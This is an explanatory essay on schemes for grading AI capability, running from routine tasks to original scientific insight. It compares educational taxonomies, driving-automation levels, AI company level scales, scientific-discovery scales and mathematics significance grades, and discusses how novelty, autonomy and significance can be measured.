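# Grading AI capability from routine tasks to original scientific insight

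## What it means to grade AI capability

Grading AI capability means placing AI systems, or the work they produce, on an ordered scheme of tiers, or levels. Most schemes start with routine tasks, which a trained person can do by following a known procedure, without new ideas. Expert recall ranks above these tasks and means finding and applying knowledge that specialists already have. The top tier is original insight, which means a hypothesis, method or concept that nobody had before and that proves valuable. Researchers, AI laboratories and international bodies have drawn up schemes roughly like this to compare systems, track progress and judge risk.

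The systems being graded are mostly large language models, which developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or searching the web, to reach a goal. The usual way to compare systems is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

### One subject at five tiers

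Prime numbers (whole numbers above 1 that only 1 and the number itself divide) supply an example for every tier.

| Tier | Kind of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out a calculation | Find out whether 221 is prime. It is not: 13 × 17 = 221. |
| 2 | State a known theorem | State the prime number theorem: for large x, about x / ln x primes lie below x. |
| 3 | Solve a hard problem whose answer specialists know | Prove that a prime lies between n and 2n for every n above 1, as Pafnuty Chebyshev did in the nineteenth century. |
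| 4 | Solve an open problem | Prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, as Yitang Zhang did in 2013. |
| 5 | Introduce a concept that creates new problems | Treat the zeta function as a function of complex numbers and tie its zeros to the primes, as Bernhard Riemann did in 1859. |

Examiners grade these tasks in different ways. Tiers 1 to 3 suit a closed-answer test, a benchmark whose correct answers the examiner knows in advance. Such tests are always at risk of contamination, the presence of a test's questions or answers in a system's training data. A model that has Chebyshev's proof in its training data may reproduce it from memory, and the examiner would then wrongly record a success at tier 3.

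Tier 4 uses open problems, which have no known published answer when the system is tested. Without an answer key, somebody has to supply a verifier, meaning a procedure, program or person that checks whether a proposed answer is correct. Expert referees verified Zhang's proof. A verifier is not enough at tier 5, because a new concept can be consistent but of no interest. The value of Riemann's concept became clear over more than a century, as mathematicians worked on the questions it raised.

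A task's tier can also change over time. In 2012, no one had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. Zhang has since proved it, so a system that sets out his argument today is doing expert recall, even if the output looks impressive.

### Where tiered schemes come from

Schemes that rank mental work from recall up to creation have a well-known precursor in education. In 1949 Benjamin Bloom, an examiner at the University of Chicago, began to gather measurement specialists twice a year to develop a common way to label examination questions, so that universities could share banks of them. Krathwohl, a member of the group, recounts this in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002). The group's *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* (1956) had six categories, ordered from simple to complex: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis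 and evaluation. The group assumed that a student had to master each category before the next.

Teachers and researchers mostly used Bloom's taxonomy to audit curricula and tests, and almost always found a heavy emphasis on recall. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding for AI. An analysis that applied Bloom's categories to the datasets used for language models found them clustered around remembering and understanding, with few that call for creative reasoning.

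In 2001 Krathwohl and others published a revision. They turned the categories into verbs (remember, understand, apply, analyze, evaluate, create) and swapped the top two, so that "create" now stands above "evaluate". They also gave up the strict hierarchy. Explaining something, which falls under "understand", can be more complex than carrying out a familiar procedure, which falls under the higher category "apply". Krathwohl claims only that if people judged the complexity of the six categories, the midpoints would probably run from simple to complex. The old "knowledge" category had mixed what a student knows with what the student does with it, so the revisers separated the two in a grid, with four kinds of knowledge down the side and the six processes along the top.

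"Create", the top level of Bloom's taxonomy, is a modest requirement. Krathwohl describes a teacher who asks her class to write a persuasive editorial in the voice of an American colonist, with at least one supporting reason that she has not taught. This assignment falls under "create", although the pupil's reason need not be new to historians. A language model that writes a decent editorial of this kind has therefore reached the top level without coming close to a discovery.

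The other ancestor is a standard for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued its levels of driving automation in 2014. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a revised edition, the levels run from 0 to 5 and divide the work of driving between a person and a system:

- At Level 0 the person does all of it.
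- At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed.
- At Level 2 it handles both, while the driver keeps watching the road.
- At Level 3 it does the whole driving task, but a person must stand ready to take over.
- At Level 4 it copes with its own failures too, though only under set conditions, such as one district or one type of road.
- At Level 5 those limits fall away.

SAE International calls these levels nominal, meaning that the numbers are names rather than ranks, and denies that Level 4 is "better" than Level 3. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, whereas a Level 3 feature for open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. This is possible because the levels combine two separate matters, what the system does and the conditions under which it does it, in one set of numbers "for simplicity". The manufacturer assigns the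 level according to what it designed the feature to do, rather than measuring it, and no set of tests could settle it conclusively.

Users of the standard do not always understand these points. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels and found a gap between what the scheme provides and what its audience understands or needs. They also concluded that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise.

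In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) name the SAE levels for cars as the precedent for their own levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI they mean, roughly, an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They credit the SAE levels with making discussion of policy and progress clearer. However, their own levels rank systems from "emerging" up to "superhuman", while SAE International says its levels are not an order of merit.

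### What an order does not give

Doing arithmetic with ranked tiers can go wrong, as the psychologist S. S. Stevens explained in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He distinguished four kinds of scale. On a nominal scale, numbers are labels, like those on football shirts. On an ordinal scale, they give only rank; his classic example is the hardness of minerals. An interval scale adds equal steps, as in degrees Celsius, and a ratio scale adds a true zero, as with length. For Stevens, a statistic suits a scale if it still holds after any renumbering that preserves the scale's meaning. For an ordinal scale, that means any renumbering that keeps the order.

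The ranking of systems by average tier can depend on how the tiers are numbered, even when their order stays the same. Suppose system A reaches tier 3 in each of three subjects, while system B reaches tiers 1, 2 and 5. A's average is 3 and B's is about 2.7, so A leads. But if someone numbers the top tier 10 instead of 5, because they think a new concept is worth far more than a solved problem, B's average rises to about 4.3 and B leads. The medians, 3 for A and 2 for B, put A ahead under both numberings.

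Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Stevens himself allowed that averaging ordinal data often "leads to fruitful results", and said that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, go further and report that statisticians have generally rejected bans of this kind. They retell a parable by Frederic Lord which shows that whether an average means anything depends on the question. In it, a professor is accused of selling freshmen football shirts with unusually low numbers. The numbers are only labels, but a statistician sensibly averages them because the complaint is that they are too low.

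This seems right. An average tier can be a reasonable summary if whoever publishes it states what each step is worth and why, perhaps in hours of expert work. Without that, the average depends on how somebody happened to number the steps.

### Four things a tier may grade

The claim that a system "has reached tier 4" can report several different facts, and schemes often run them together.

One way to grade a task is by how hard it is for people. A finer measure is the demand level, which rates how much of a given ability the task requires on a numbered scale. Difficulty for people doesn't reliably predict difficulty for machines. A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers that most adults could not, and Fang and colleagues describe language models that do well on difficult multi-step reasoning but are still unreliable at counting.

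How well the system does the task is a separate matter. Two models can both be said to have proved a theorem even if one succeeds in one of a hundred attempts and the other in ninety. Performance also varies from task to task. Morris and colleagues judged in September 2023 that the leading language models matched a typical skilled adult at short essays and simple code, but fell below that standard on most tasks, including mathematics. They gave the models one overall level and recommended that developers also publish the levels their models reach on different tasks.

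Another dimension is autonomy, or how much of the work the system did without essential human intervention. When an AI is said to have found a proof, a mathematician may have chosen the problem, suggested the key step and discarded many failed attempts. The SAE levels mainly measure autonomy. Bloom's categories leave it out because an examination assumes that the student works alone.

Finally, a tier may grade the result by its novelty (nobody had known or published it before) and its significance (how much it matters to its field, regardless of who or what produced it). These can vary independently of each other and of the other things a tier may grade. For example, almost certainly nobody has ever tested whether a randomly chosen 300-digit number is prime, so the question is, strictly speaking, an open problem. A standard program can answer it quickly, correctly and without help, which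 no unaided person could do. The result is new but worthless, yet a careless reading of the five tiers would place it in tier 4.

### New to whom?

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguishes "psychological" from "historical" creativity in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010). A psychologically creative idea is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, even if others had it earlier. An idea is historically creative if, so far as anyone knows, nobody else has had it before. Teachers often see the psychological kind, when a child works out something that has been in textbooks for years.

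In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden gives the example of a girl who comes up with an image that Shakespeare had already used in *Macbeth*. Boden thinks she deserves credit unless the adult talking with her had been steering her towards figures of speech and had mentioned some of the key ideas. This exception matters for AI systems because a language model has been trained on a very large share of everything ever written, and a user's prompt may contain further hints. Outsiders can seldom examine the training data, which they would need to do to show that an idea is new to the model. Showing that it is new to history requires a search of the literature, including obscure work.

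A closed-answer test can never demonstrate historical novelty, because the examiner had the answer first. At best, it shows that the system found for itself something people already knew. Novelty of either kind is also not enough for creativity, which Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* defines as the ability to generate ideas that are both novel and valuable. She gives "valuable" a wide range of meanings, from useful to beautiful to richly complex, so somebody has to decide which of them counts.

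### Five views and four questions

Researchers disagree about which of these things a grading scheme should record, and five views cover most of the ground.

- A single ordered scale, from routine tasks up to discovery, is enough to describe how far AI has come.
- Performance, autonomy and significance each need a scale of their own, because a system can stand high on one and low on another.
- A profile of many abilities, set against the demand levels of tasks, is more informative than any overall level.
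- Original insight is a different kind of ability from those on the lower tiers, so that more of the same progress need not lead to it.
- Discovery is search plus checking: a system that generates enough candidates and has a good verifier can make discoveries without any special faculty of insight.

Views on how to grade AI capability differ on four questions. The first is whether AI systems reach the tiers in order. If they do not, a single scale loses much of its point. The second is whether an apparently new result is new or the system retrieved it, and much of the evidence for machine discovery depends on the answer. The third is whether people can judge originality reliably. If experts cannot agree on what is original, a top tier defined by originality has no firm boundary. The fourth is whether success in mathematics, where a program can often check a proof, carries over to experimental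 science, where checking a result may take a year of laboratory work. This last question is the hardest for the view that discovery is search plus checking, because that approach is most promising where checking is easy.

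## One scale that ends in discovery

People who ask about AI progress mostly want to know how far it has come, and they can learn that more easily from "Level 3 of 5" than from forty benchmark scores. A good reason to put original insight at or near the top of such a scale is that a system that finds new knowledge can change what work there is to do, including the work of building better AI systems, while one that applies existing knowledge makes existing work cheaper. If discovery draws on every ability below it, a single number also shows how far a system has progressed toward it.

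### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, showed its employees five levels for tracking its progress. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* made the scale public, and The Decoder listed the levels:

- Level 1, chatbots, can hold a conversation in natural language.
- Level 2, reasoners, can apply logic and solve problems as well as a human.
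- Level 3, agents, can also take actions.
- Level 4, innovators, can make new inventions.
- Level 5, organizations, can do the work of an entire organization.

OpenAI's executives told staff that the company was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, quotes a fuller description of Level 2 as AI that can do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. She also noticed that the list left out AGI, the company's stated goal, and asked whether OpenAI would claim it at Level 4, Level 5 or a Level 6. The Decoder matched AGI to Level 5 because OpenAI's charter describes AGI as AI that surpasses humans at most economically valuable work.

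The two reports differ on Level 4. In The Decoder's list, a Level 4 system is an innovator that makes inventions itself, while in Goldman's account it is AI that can "aid in invention". Goldman's wording is much weaker, since even a pocket calculator can aid in invention, and language models probably met it years ago.

OpenAI has since announced results that bear on the stronger wording. In May 2026 it reported that an internal general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The conjecture goes back to a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Leading mathematicians verified and refined the result. OpenAI called it the first time an AI system had autonomously solved a prominent open problem in mathematics, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman wants to 'increase efforts on developing personal AGI'*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's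 chief executive, presented it as an example of AGI speeding up research.

He did not present it as Level 4. The company's June 2026 plan, which Altman and Pachocki (2026) set out in *Built for broad benefit*, has three goals: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and a "personal AGI" for everyone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announces an "automated research intern". The five levels appear in neither document. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" when the company released its GPT-6 Astra model that month. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Days earlier, Altman had said AGI was at best "a very poorly defined term", a remark repeated in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial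 general intelligence with Astra model release*.

OpenAI has moved from numbered levels to describing an era, which is harder to check. If its account of the Erdős result is right and a mathematical disproof counts as an invention, one of its models has done Level 4 work at least once. The reported definitions don't specify how often a model must do such work to count as an innovator.

### Scales written for science

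OpenAI published its levels as one-line labels. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI systems that do research, formally defines each of its four levels.

At Level 1, the "computational oracle", a scientist supplies N examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct output yᵢ. Training finds the model M with the smallest average error, (1/N) Σ loss(M(xᵢ), yᵢ). The model only answers new questions of the same kind.

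At Level 2, the "automated research assistant", the scientist supplies a goal and a set of tools. The system chooses a finite series of actions, such as running a batch of experiments, and then returns control to the scientist.

At Level 3, the "autonomous scientific partner", the work has no fixed end. The system forms, tests and revises hypotheses, aiming to maximize the expected value of Σ γᵗIₜ, where Iₜ is the information it gains about its hypotheses at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later gains less weight. Wei and colleagues place several existing systems at this level, including Coscientist, which planned and carried out a chemical reaction, and Robin, which proposed a new therapeutic use for an existing drug.

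Level 4, the "generative architect", is a possible future system that would choose the framework with the greatest "generative potential" from all possible scientific frameworks (methods, tools and concepts). Generative potential, written Φ, is the power and scope of the new questions that a framework opens up.

These definitions contain the best argument for a single scale, although Wei and colleagues do not state it. At each level the system is free to vary something that people held fixed at the level below: first its answers, then its actions, then its hypotheses, and finally the framework in which the hypotheses make sense. Each freedom includes the earlier ones, so the order of the levels is not arbitrary.

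This scale requires original insight at both Level 3, which calls for "novel and non-obvious hypotheses", and Level 4, which adds new frameworks. The difference is like that between Yitang Zhang's theorem about pairs of primes and Riemann's use of the zeta function.

The problem is with the top level, Level 4. The survey has no procedure for calculating Φ, and it is hard to see how there could be one. Riemann published his idea in 1859, and 37 years passed before mathematicians used it to prove the prime number theorem. Wei and colleagues suggest a "Nobel-Turing Test", which a system would pass by making a Nobel-worthy discovery. This test would not distinguish Level 4 from Level 3 either. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren shared the 2005 prize in medicine for finding that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. They found an important new fact with established methods, and a Level 3 system could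 in principle do the same.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists*, describe a similar six-level scale, from "no AI" at Level 0 to the "pioneer" at Level 5, which formulates new scientific principles without human involvement. They equate Level 3 with undergraduate and master's level, Level 4 with doctorate and professor level, and Level 5 with abilities beyond human. Level 3 also requires a system to work in the physical world, with robots. A program that proved a hundred open theorems without a robot would therefore stay at Level 2, below a laboratory robot with the abilities of a master's student. Laboratory work matters for much of science, but this odd result arises because the scale combines it with insight, which is a separate requirement.

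### The Wiener, Turing and Popper tests

The university textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into four levels and proposes a test for entry to each level above the lowest.

| Level | What the system can do | Test for entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learn the patterns in data that carry knowledge, and regenerate such data | None |
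| 2 | Keep learning on its own, and correct what it knows from new observations | Wiener test |
| 3 | Understand and create abstract concepts and laws, and apply them by deduction | Turing test |
| 4 | Form new scientific hypotheses or mathematical conjectures, and verify or falsify them | Popper test |

Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. The Turing test in the table differs from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a person questions a machine and judges its replies. Buchanan and colleagues think most human judges know too little science and judge too subjectively. They want a certified body with a scientific protocol to run all three tests.

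The scale's stages follow an order taken from nature. Genes came first and store what a species has learned. Brains let an individual learn within its lifetime, language lets a society share what its members know, and science lets people propose and refute theories. On this account, each stage corrects errors faster than the one before.

That is a reasonable history of animals and people, but machines need not repeat it. Language models started with the writing of whole societies, including their mathematics, and never had an animal's ability to keep learning from experience. Buchanan and colleagues describe existing models as "open-loop", meaning that the models cannot revise what they have learned unless people retrain them. Such a model would fail the Wiener test. Yet OpenAI reports that one of its models disproved a conjecture by deduction, which is half of what Level 4 requires. If that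 report is right, a system does not have to be able to keep learning before it can make discoveries.

Buchanan and colleagues could reply that a model may have absorbed statistical patterns from a vast number of worked deductions and may exploit them without understanding deduction. But they call the difference between memorizing and understanding an open question, and nobody can run their Turing test until somebody settles it. Their textbook specifies what each test should detect but sets no tasks or pass mark. As an example of failure, they write that leading language models struggle to say whether 3.11 is larger than 3.9, but they concede in a footnote that some models no longer make this mistake.

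### Does discovery use the lower abilities?

All these scales rest on three arguments for ranking discovery highest. The most natural is that discovery depends on the other abilities. A mathematician proving a new theorem also calculates, recalls known theorems and solves known types of problem. Mathematicians need these skills to get far, but may have them and still never prove anything new. If this holds in general, a system that can make discoveries also has all the abilities ranked below discovery.

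Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi quotes the system card, the safety report published with the model. It says that in an exercise with teams of scientists, the model was "highly capable" at supporting literature review and computational analysis, but overestimated how new minor variations on existing work were. This is what we would expect from a system that, on this scale, has expert recall but hasn't reached the next tier. It also shows one way discovery depends on recall, because judging whether an idea is new requires knowing what others have already done.

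A much older case points the other way. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin had a computer search for an exception, and it found one:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

The machine disproved a conjecture nearly two centuries old, although it could do only routine arithmetic. It had no knowledge of theorems and could not have passed a school examination. A scale that grades results would move it straight from the tier of calculation to the tier of open problems.

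A defender of the single scale would answer that Lander and Parkin had the higher abilities and used the computer as a tool. They picked the conjecture, saw that a search was feasible and wrote the program. I think this answer is correct, and it narrows the argument. Discovery does need the lower abilities, but they can be spread across a team of people and machines, and which ones it needs, and how much of each, depends on the problem. A system that helped to make a discovery therefore doesn't necessarily have every ability on the tiers below. We can safely infer that it does only if it worked alone and on many different problems.

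### No answer key

Closed-answer tests stop working at the top of these scales, so only the top tier seems to require a system to be right about questions on which nobody can yet correct it.

One proposal tries to supply the missing key. *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024) sets out seven tests in which a system has to rediscover something that science already knows, such as the heliocentric model, in which the planets circle the sun. The examiner has the answer and the system does not. Each test must meet three criteria:

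- It concerns the key to an important discovery in the history of science.
- A system can make the discovery digitally, without touching the physical world.
- The discovery is possible from a well-defined source, such as one dataset or a set of interactive software libraries.

The last criterion addresses contamination. An important discovery leaves traces throughout later writing, including textbooks and descriptions of every technology that depends on it, so no general training set can leave it out. A standard language model has been trained on thousands of statements that the earth goes round the sun, so it cannot be used for the test, which requires a system built from restricted data. The other criteria exclude chemistry, biology and geology, where discovery usually needs physical experiments or where observations are too few.

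A system that passed would have made a discovery that was new to it, which Boden calls psychological creativity. It would have the ability that the top tier is meant to capture, even though an answer key existed. Whether a key exists depends on what people know at the time of the test, so we can infer little from it about what the system had to do.

The argument also covers too many tasks, including determining whether a random 300-digit number is prime. Tasks without an answer key differ enormously in how hard the answer is to check. Anyone can verify Lander and Parkin's sum by hand in half an hour, but the generative potential of a new framework may take generations to assess. The argument still shows that examiners must use different methods at the top of the scale than lower down, so it is risky to treat a success there as one more step of the same size.

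### Few people manage it

Nearly every adult can follow a procedure, fewer have expert knowledge of anything, and very few make a significant discovery. A scale that ranks tasks by how few people can do them therefore puts discovery at the top. Zhang and colleagues use this reasoning when they attach degrees and professorships to their levels, as did OpenAI when it compared a reasoner to a person with a doctorate.

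Rarity is a poor guide to ability, even among people. Most people who could make discoveries never get the time, training or laboratory to do so. Discoveries are also rare partly by definition. If two students independently prove the same conjecture a week apart, only the first proof is new, although both students did the same work. Many rare feats, such as reciting tens of thousands of digits of pi, require no insight. Rarity among people is an even worse guide to the ability of machines, because few machines can do some tasks that are common among people, and the reverse is also true.

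Rarity among people is the right measure only for judging how dangerous an AI's skills are. When few people have a dangerous skill, that scarcity protects everyone else. An AI that supplies the skill removes the protection, however easy or hard the task is for the AI.

### Known and novel threats

AI companies use a short version of the single scale to decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which follow the division between expert recall and original insight. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could functionally replace the expert talent whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

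In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released on 1 September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, it reached the same verdict in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2 either. thezvi agrees with that decision but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what kind of higher score would have triggered the threshold.

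The definition has also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the policy, so CB-2 ratings from before and after the change may not mean quite the same thing.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Anthropic also rates Mythos 5.2 below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. These assessments are compatible because CB-2 concerns whether a model can stand in for scarce experts in one dangerous field, and a result in theoretical physics is weak evidence about that. "Has reached original insight" is therefore too coarse a statement for a safety decision, which needs the model's level in a particular field.

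CB-1 and CB-2 differ in the level of expertise they describe as well as the novelty of the weapon. CB-1 refers to what a person with basic training could do with the model's help, and CB-2 to the experts the model could replace. Expertise and novelty usually increase together, because novel weapons require more experts than known ones, so thresholds that combine them are workable for a company deciding on safeguards.

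OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, draws a similar line in more general terms. Under the April 2025 version, a capability is High if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI rates each field separately, and in September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Formosa Deportiva's report quotes the part of the definition about hacking that "could lead to catastrophe from unilateral actors", which concerns how much damage a single attacker could do.

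Severity is less closely tied to novelty in hacking than in weapons development. A model may find a software flaw that nobody knew about through a thorough but standard search, like the one Lander and Parkin's computer ran. The flaw would be new and dangerous, but finding it would have required no new idea. A Critical rating in cybersecurity is therefore not evidence that Astra has reached a tier defined by original insight.

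### Skill, autonomy and size

The most serious objection to OpenAI's scale is that it measures different things at different levels. Reasoners differ from chatbots in skill, agents from reasoners in autonomy, innovators from agents in the novelty of what they produce, and organizations from innovators in the amount and variety of work they cover. Morris and colleagues' levels at least all measure performance.

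Because the levels measure different things, a system can meet a higher level and miss a lower one. A model that disproves a conjecture by reasoning alone, without tools, does Level 4 work without being a Level 3 agent. Many agents running an insurance office by established procedures would do the work of an organization without inventing anything.

The best reply is that the five levels do measure one thing, how much of a job people can hand over. People can hand a chatbot a question, a reasoner a problem, an agent a task with many steps, an innovator a problem for which no method exists, and an organization the whole enterprise. On this reading, skill and autonomy are closely connected. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), while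 one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it about 82% of the time. A modest gain in skill turns a system that needs constant supervision into one that people can mostly leave alone, so it makes sense for agents to come after reasoners. Innovators come before organizations because when an enterprise meets a new problem, a person must step in if the system cannot solve it.

This reply preserves most of the order, but if the scale measures delegation, discovery is one stage on the way to running an organization, and the scale no longer ends in discovery. The events of 2026 also fit the reply poorly. OpenAI announced the disproof of the Erdős conjecture in May, and in September it wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its research agents produced. A striking discovery thus came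 while people were still doing much of the work that innovators should take over if the scale measures delegation.

It is fair to say that one discovery does not make an AI system an innovator, just as one good answer did not make a system a reasoner. If so, the level needs a success rate, a range of problems, and a rule about how much help people may give. OpenAI's levels, as reported, include none of these.

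## Separate scales for performance, autonomy and significance

A success rate, a range of problems and a rule about human help measure different things, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. A chess program can beat every human player but still need a person to start each game. An agent can work all night without supervision and produce a report of no interest. A single grade such as "Level 4" hides these differences, although the people who use it often need to know about only one of them. A regulator wants to know how closely somebody must watch the system, while a mathematician wants to know whether its theorem is any good.

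*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, separates an agent's autonomy from its capability, meaning how well it performs on benchmarks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four scales: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Their reason is that rules that ignore degrees of autonomy treat an agent that executes a fixed workflow like one that acts independently. This either burdens the harmless agent or leaves the risky one with too little oversight.

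### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues arranged their levels of AGI in a grid. The rows are levels of performance, and the columns separate narrow systems, which handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
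| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, image generators | None yet |
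| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

From Level 2 upward, the comparison group is adults who have the relevant skill. Most people speak no Finnish, for example, so a poor Finnish translator would be far above the 90th percentile of all adults but near the bottom among people who translate Finnish.

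A general system reaches a level by meeting its threshold on most cognitive tasks. A "Competent AGI" would match at least the median skilled adult on most of them, and could be superhuman at a few. Morris and colleagues do not specify what share of tasks counts as "most", but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. They leave the choice of tasks to a future benchmark. Until that benchmark exists, any placement in the general column is an informed estimate.

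Autonomy has its own scale, which describes how people and a system divide the work:

- At Level 0 the person does everything.
- At Level 1 the AI is a tool. The person controls the task and hands over mundane parts of it, such as checking grammar.
- At Level 2 it is a consultant, with a substantial role but only when the person calls on it.
- At Level 3 it is a collaborator, and the two coordinate goals and tasks as equals.
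- At Level 4 it is an expert that drives the work, while the person gives guidance or does subtasks.
- At Level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent.

Morris and colleagues argue that better performance "unlocks" higher autonomy but does not dictate it. The chess program Stockfish is at the top of the performance scale, but a player who trains with such a program is using it as a Level 3 collaborator. They also think people will sometimes rightly choose Level 0, as when an examiner tests a learner driver in a car with no automation.

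Large research facilities give another reason to stop short of full autonomy. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) proposes levels for national facilities shared by many research groups, where a failure at an experimental station is expensive and every group's experiment is different. It treats Level 5, in which a system forms the hypothesis and runs the experiment alone, as an unacceptable operational risk there, and aims for Levels 3 and 4 instead. Since more autonomy may be unwelcome even though better performance is nearly always welcome, a score that adds the two can rise when a facility becomes worse to work in.

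Performance and autonomy usually rise together, as Morris and colleagues expect, but they need separate scales because anyone can give an incompetent system full control. Safety assessors most need to spot that combination, and an average of the two scales would make it look like moderate competence under moderate supervision.

### No percentile for a new result

A percentile is a rank within a group, so it works only for tasks on which human results vary, such as essay writing and chess. It doesn't work for an open problem, because nobody has solved it and every expert therefore scores zero.

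If 200 number theorists have tried and failed to solve a problem, a system that solves it outperforms them all and is superhuman at that task, while one that fails ties with them. The grade for solving it would be the same whether the result was a minor lemma or a proof that changed the field. Morris and colleagues accept that a task beyond all human skill counts as superhuman by definition, and give talking with animals as a possible example. Their scale shows whether a system has surpassed the best human, but doesn't measure by how much.

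Chess has such a unit because programs can play one another, whereas theorems can't be matched against each other. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated D points above an opponent should on average score 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available points, which is about 76% for a lead of 200. The formula works equally well for two people or two programs, so ratings can keep rising long after humans have stopped being part of the comparison.

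Grading mathematical research by percentile would still require a scale of significance. An evaluator could compare a system's output over a year with that of working mathematicians, and this broader task would again give a spread of human results. But the evaluator would have to decide how many minor results equal one major one before calculating any percentile.

### Two scales for mathematics

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published such a scale in February 2026 along with results from Aletheia, a mathematics agent. Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language, then checks and revises it until the proof passes or the attempts run out. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) argues for a standard way to report such results because few people can judge them and many have reasons to exaggerate. AI companies want to impress, and mathematicians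 have found that crediting an AI brings their own work more attention.

The autonomy scale has three grades. H (primarily human) means that people produce the core mathematics and the AI does at most minor work, such as a literature search or a routine proof. C (collaboration) means that both make essential contributions. A means that the AI produces the core mathematics without essential human intervention, although human authors remain responsible for the paper.

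A separate scale grades the significance of the result.

| Level | Significance | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty | Suitable for an olympiad or a doctoral student's exercise |
| 1 | Minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a research paper |
| 2 | Publication grade | Publishable in a research journal in good standing |
| 3 | Major advance | Published in one of the five leading general mathematics journals |
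| 4 | Landmark breakthrough | Of generational importance, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

The eigenweights paper is graded A2. Eigenweights are constants in a formula from arithmetic geometry, and Tony Feng, Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang had calculated some of them without finding a general method. One family of eigenweights was already in an internal Google benchmark, where an earlier model found a solution that the three preferred to their own. They then asked Aletheia about the general case in three queries, one for each type of mathematical group. It answered all three correctly, using techniques from algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to the mathematicians. The paper is graded A because people posed the questions and wrote the paper but supplied none of the mathematics. The 2 was a forecast when Feng and colleagues gave it, because they had submitted the paper but no journal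 had yet accepted it.

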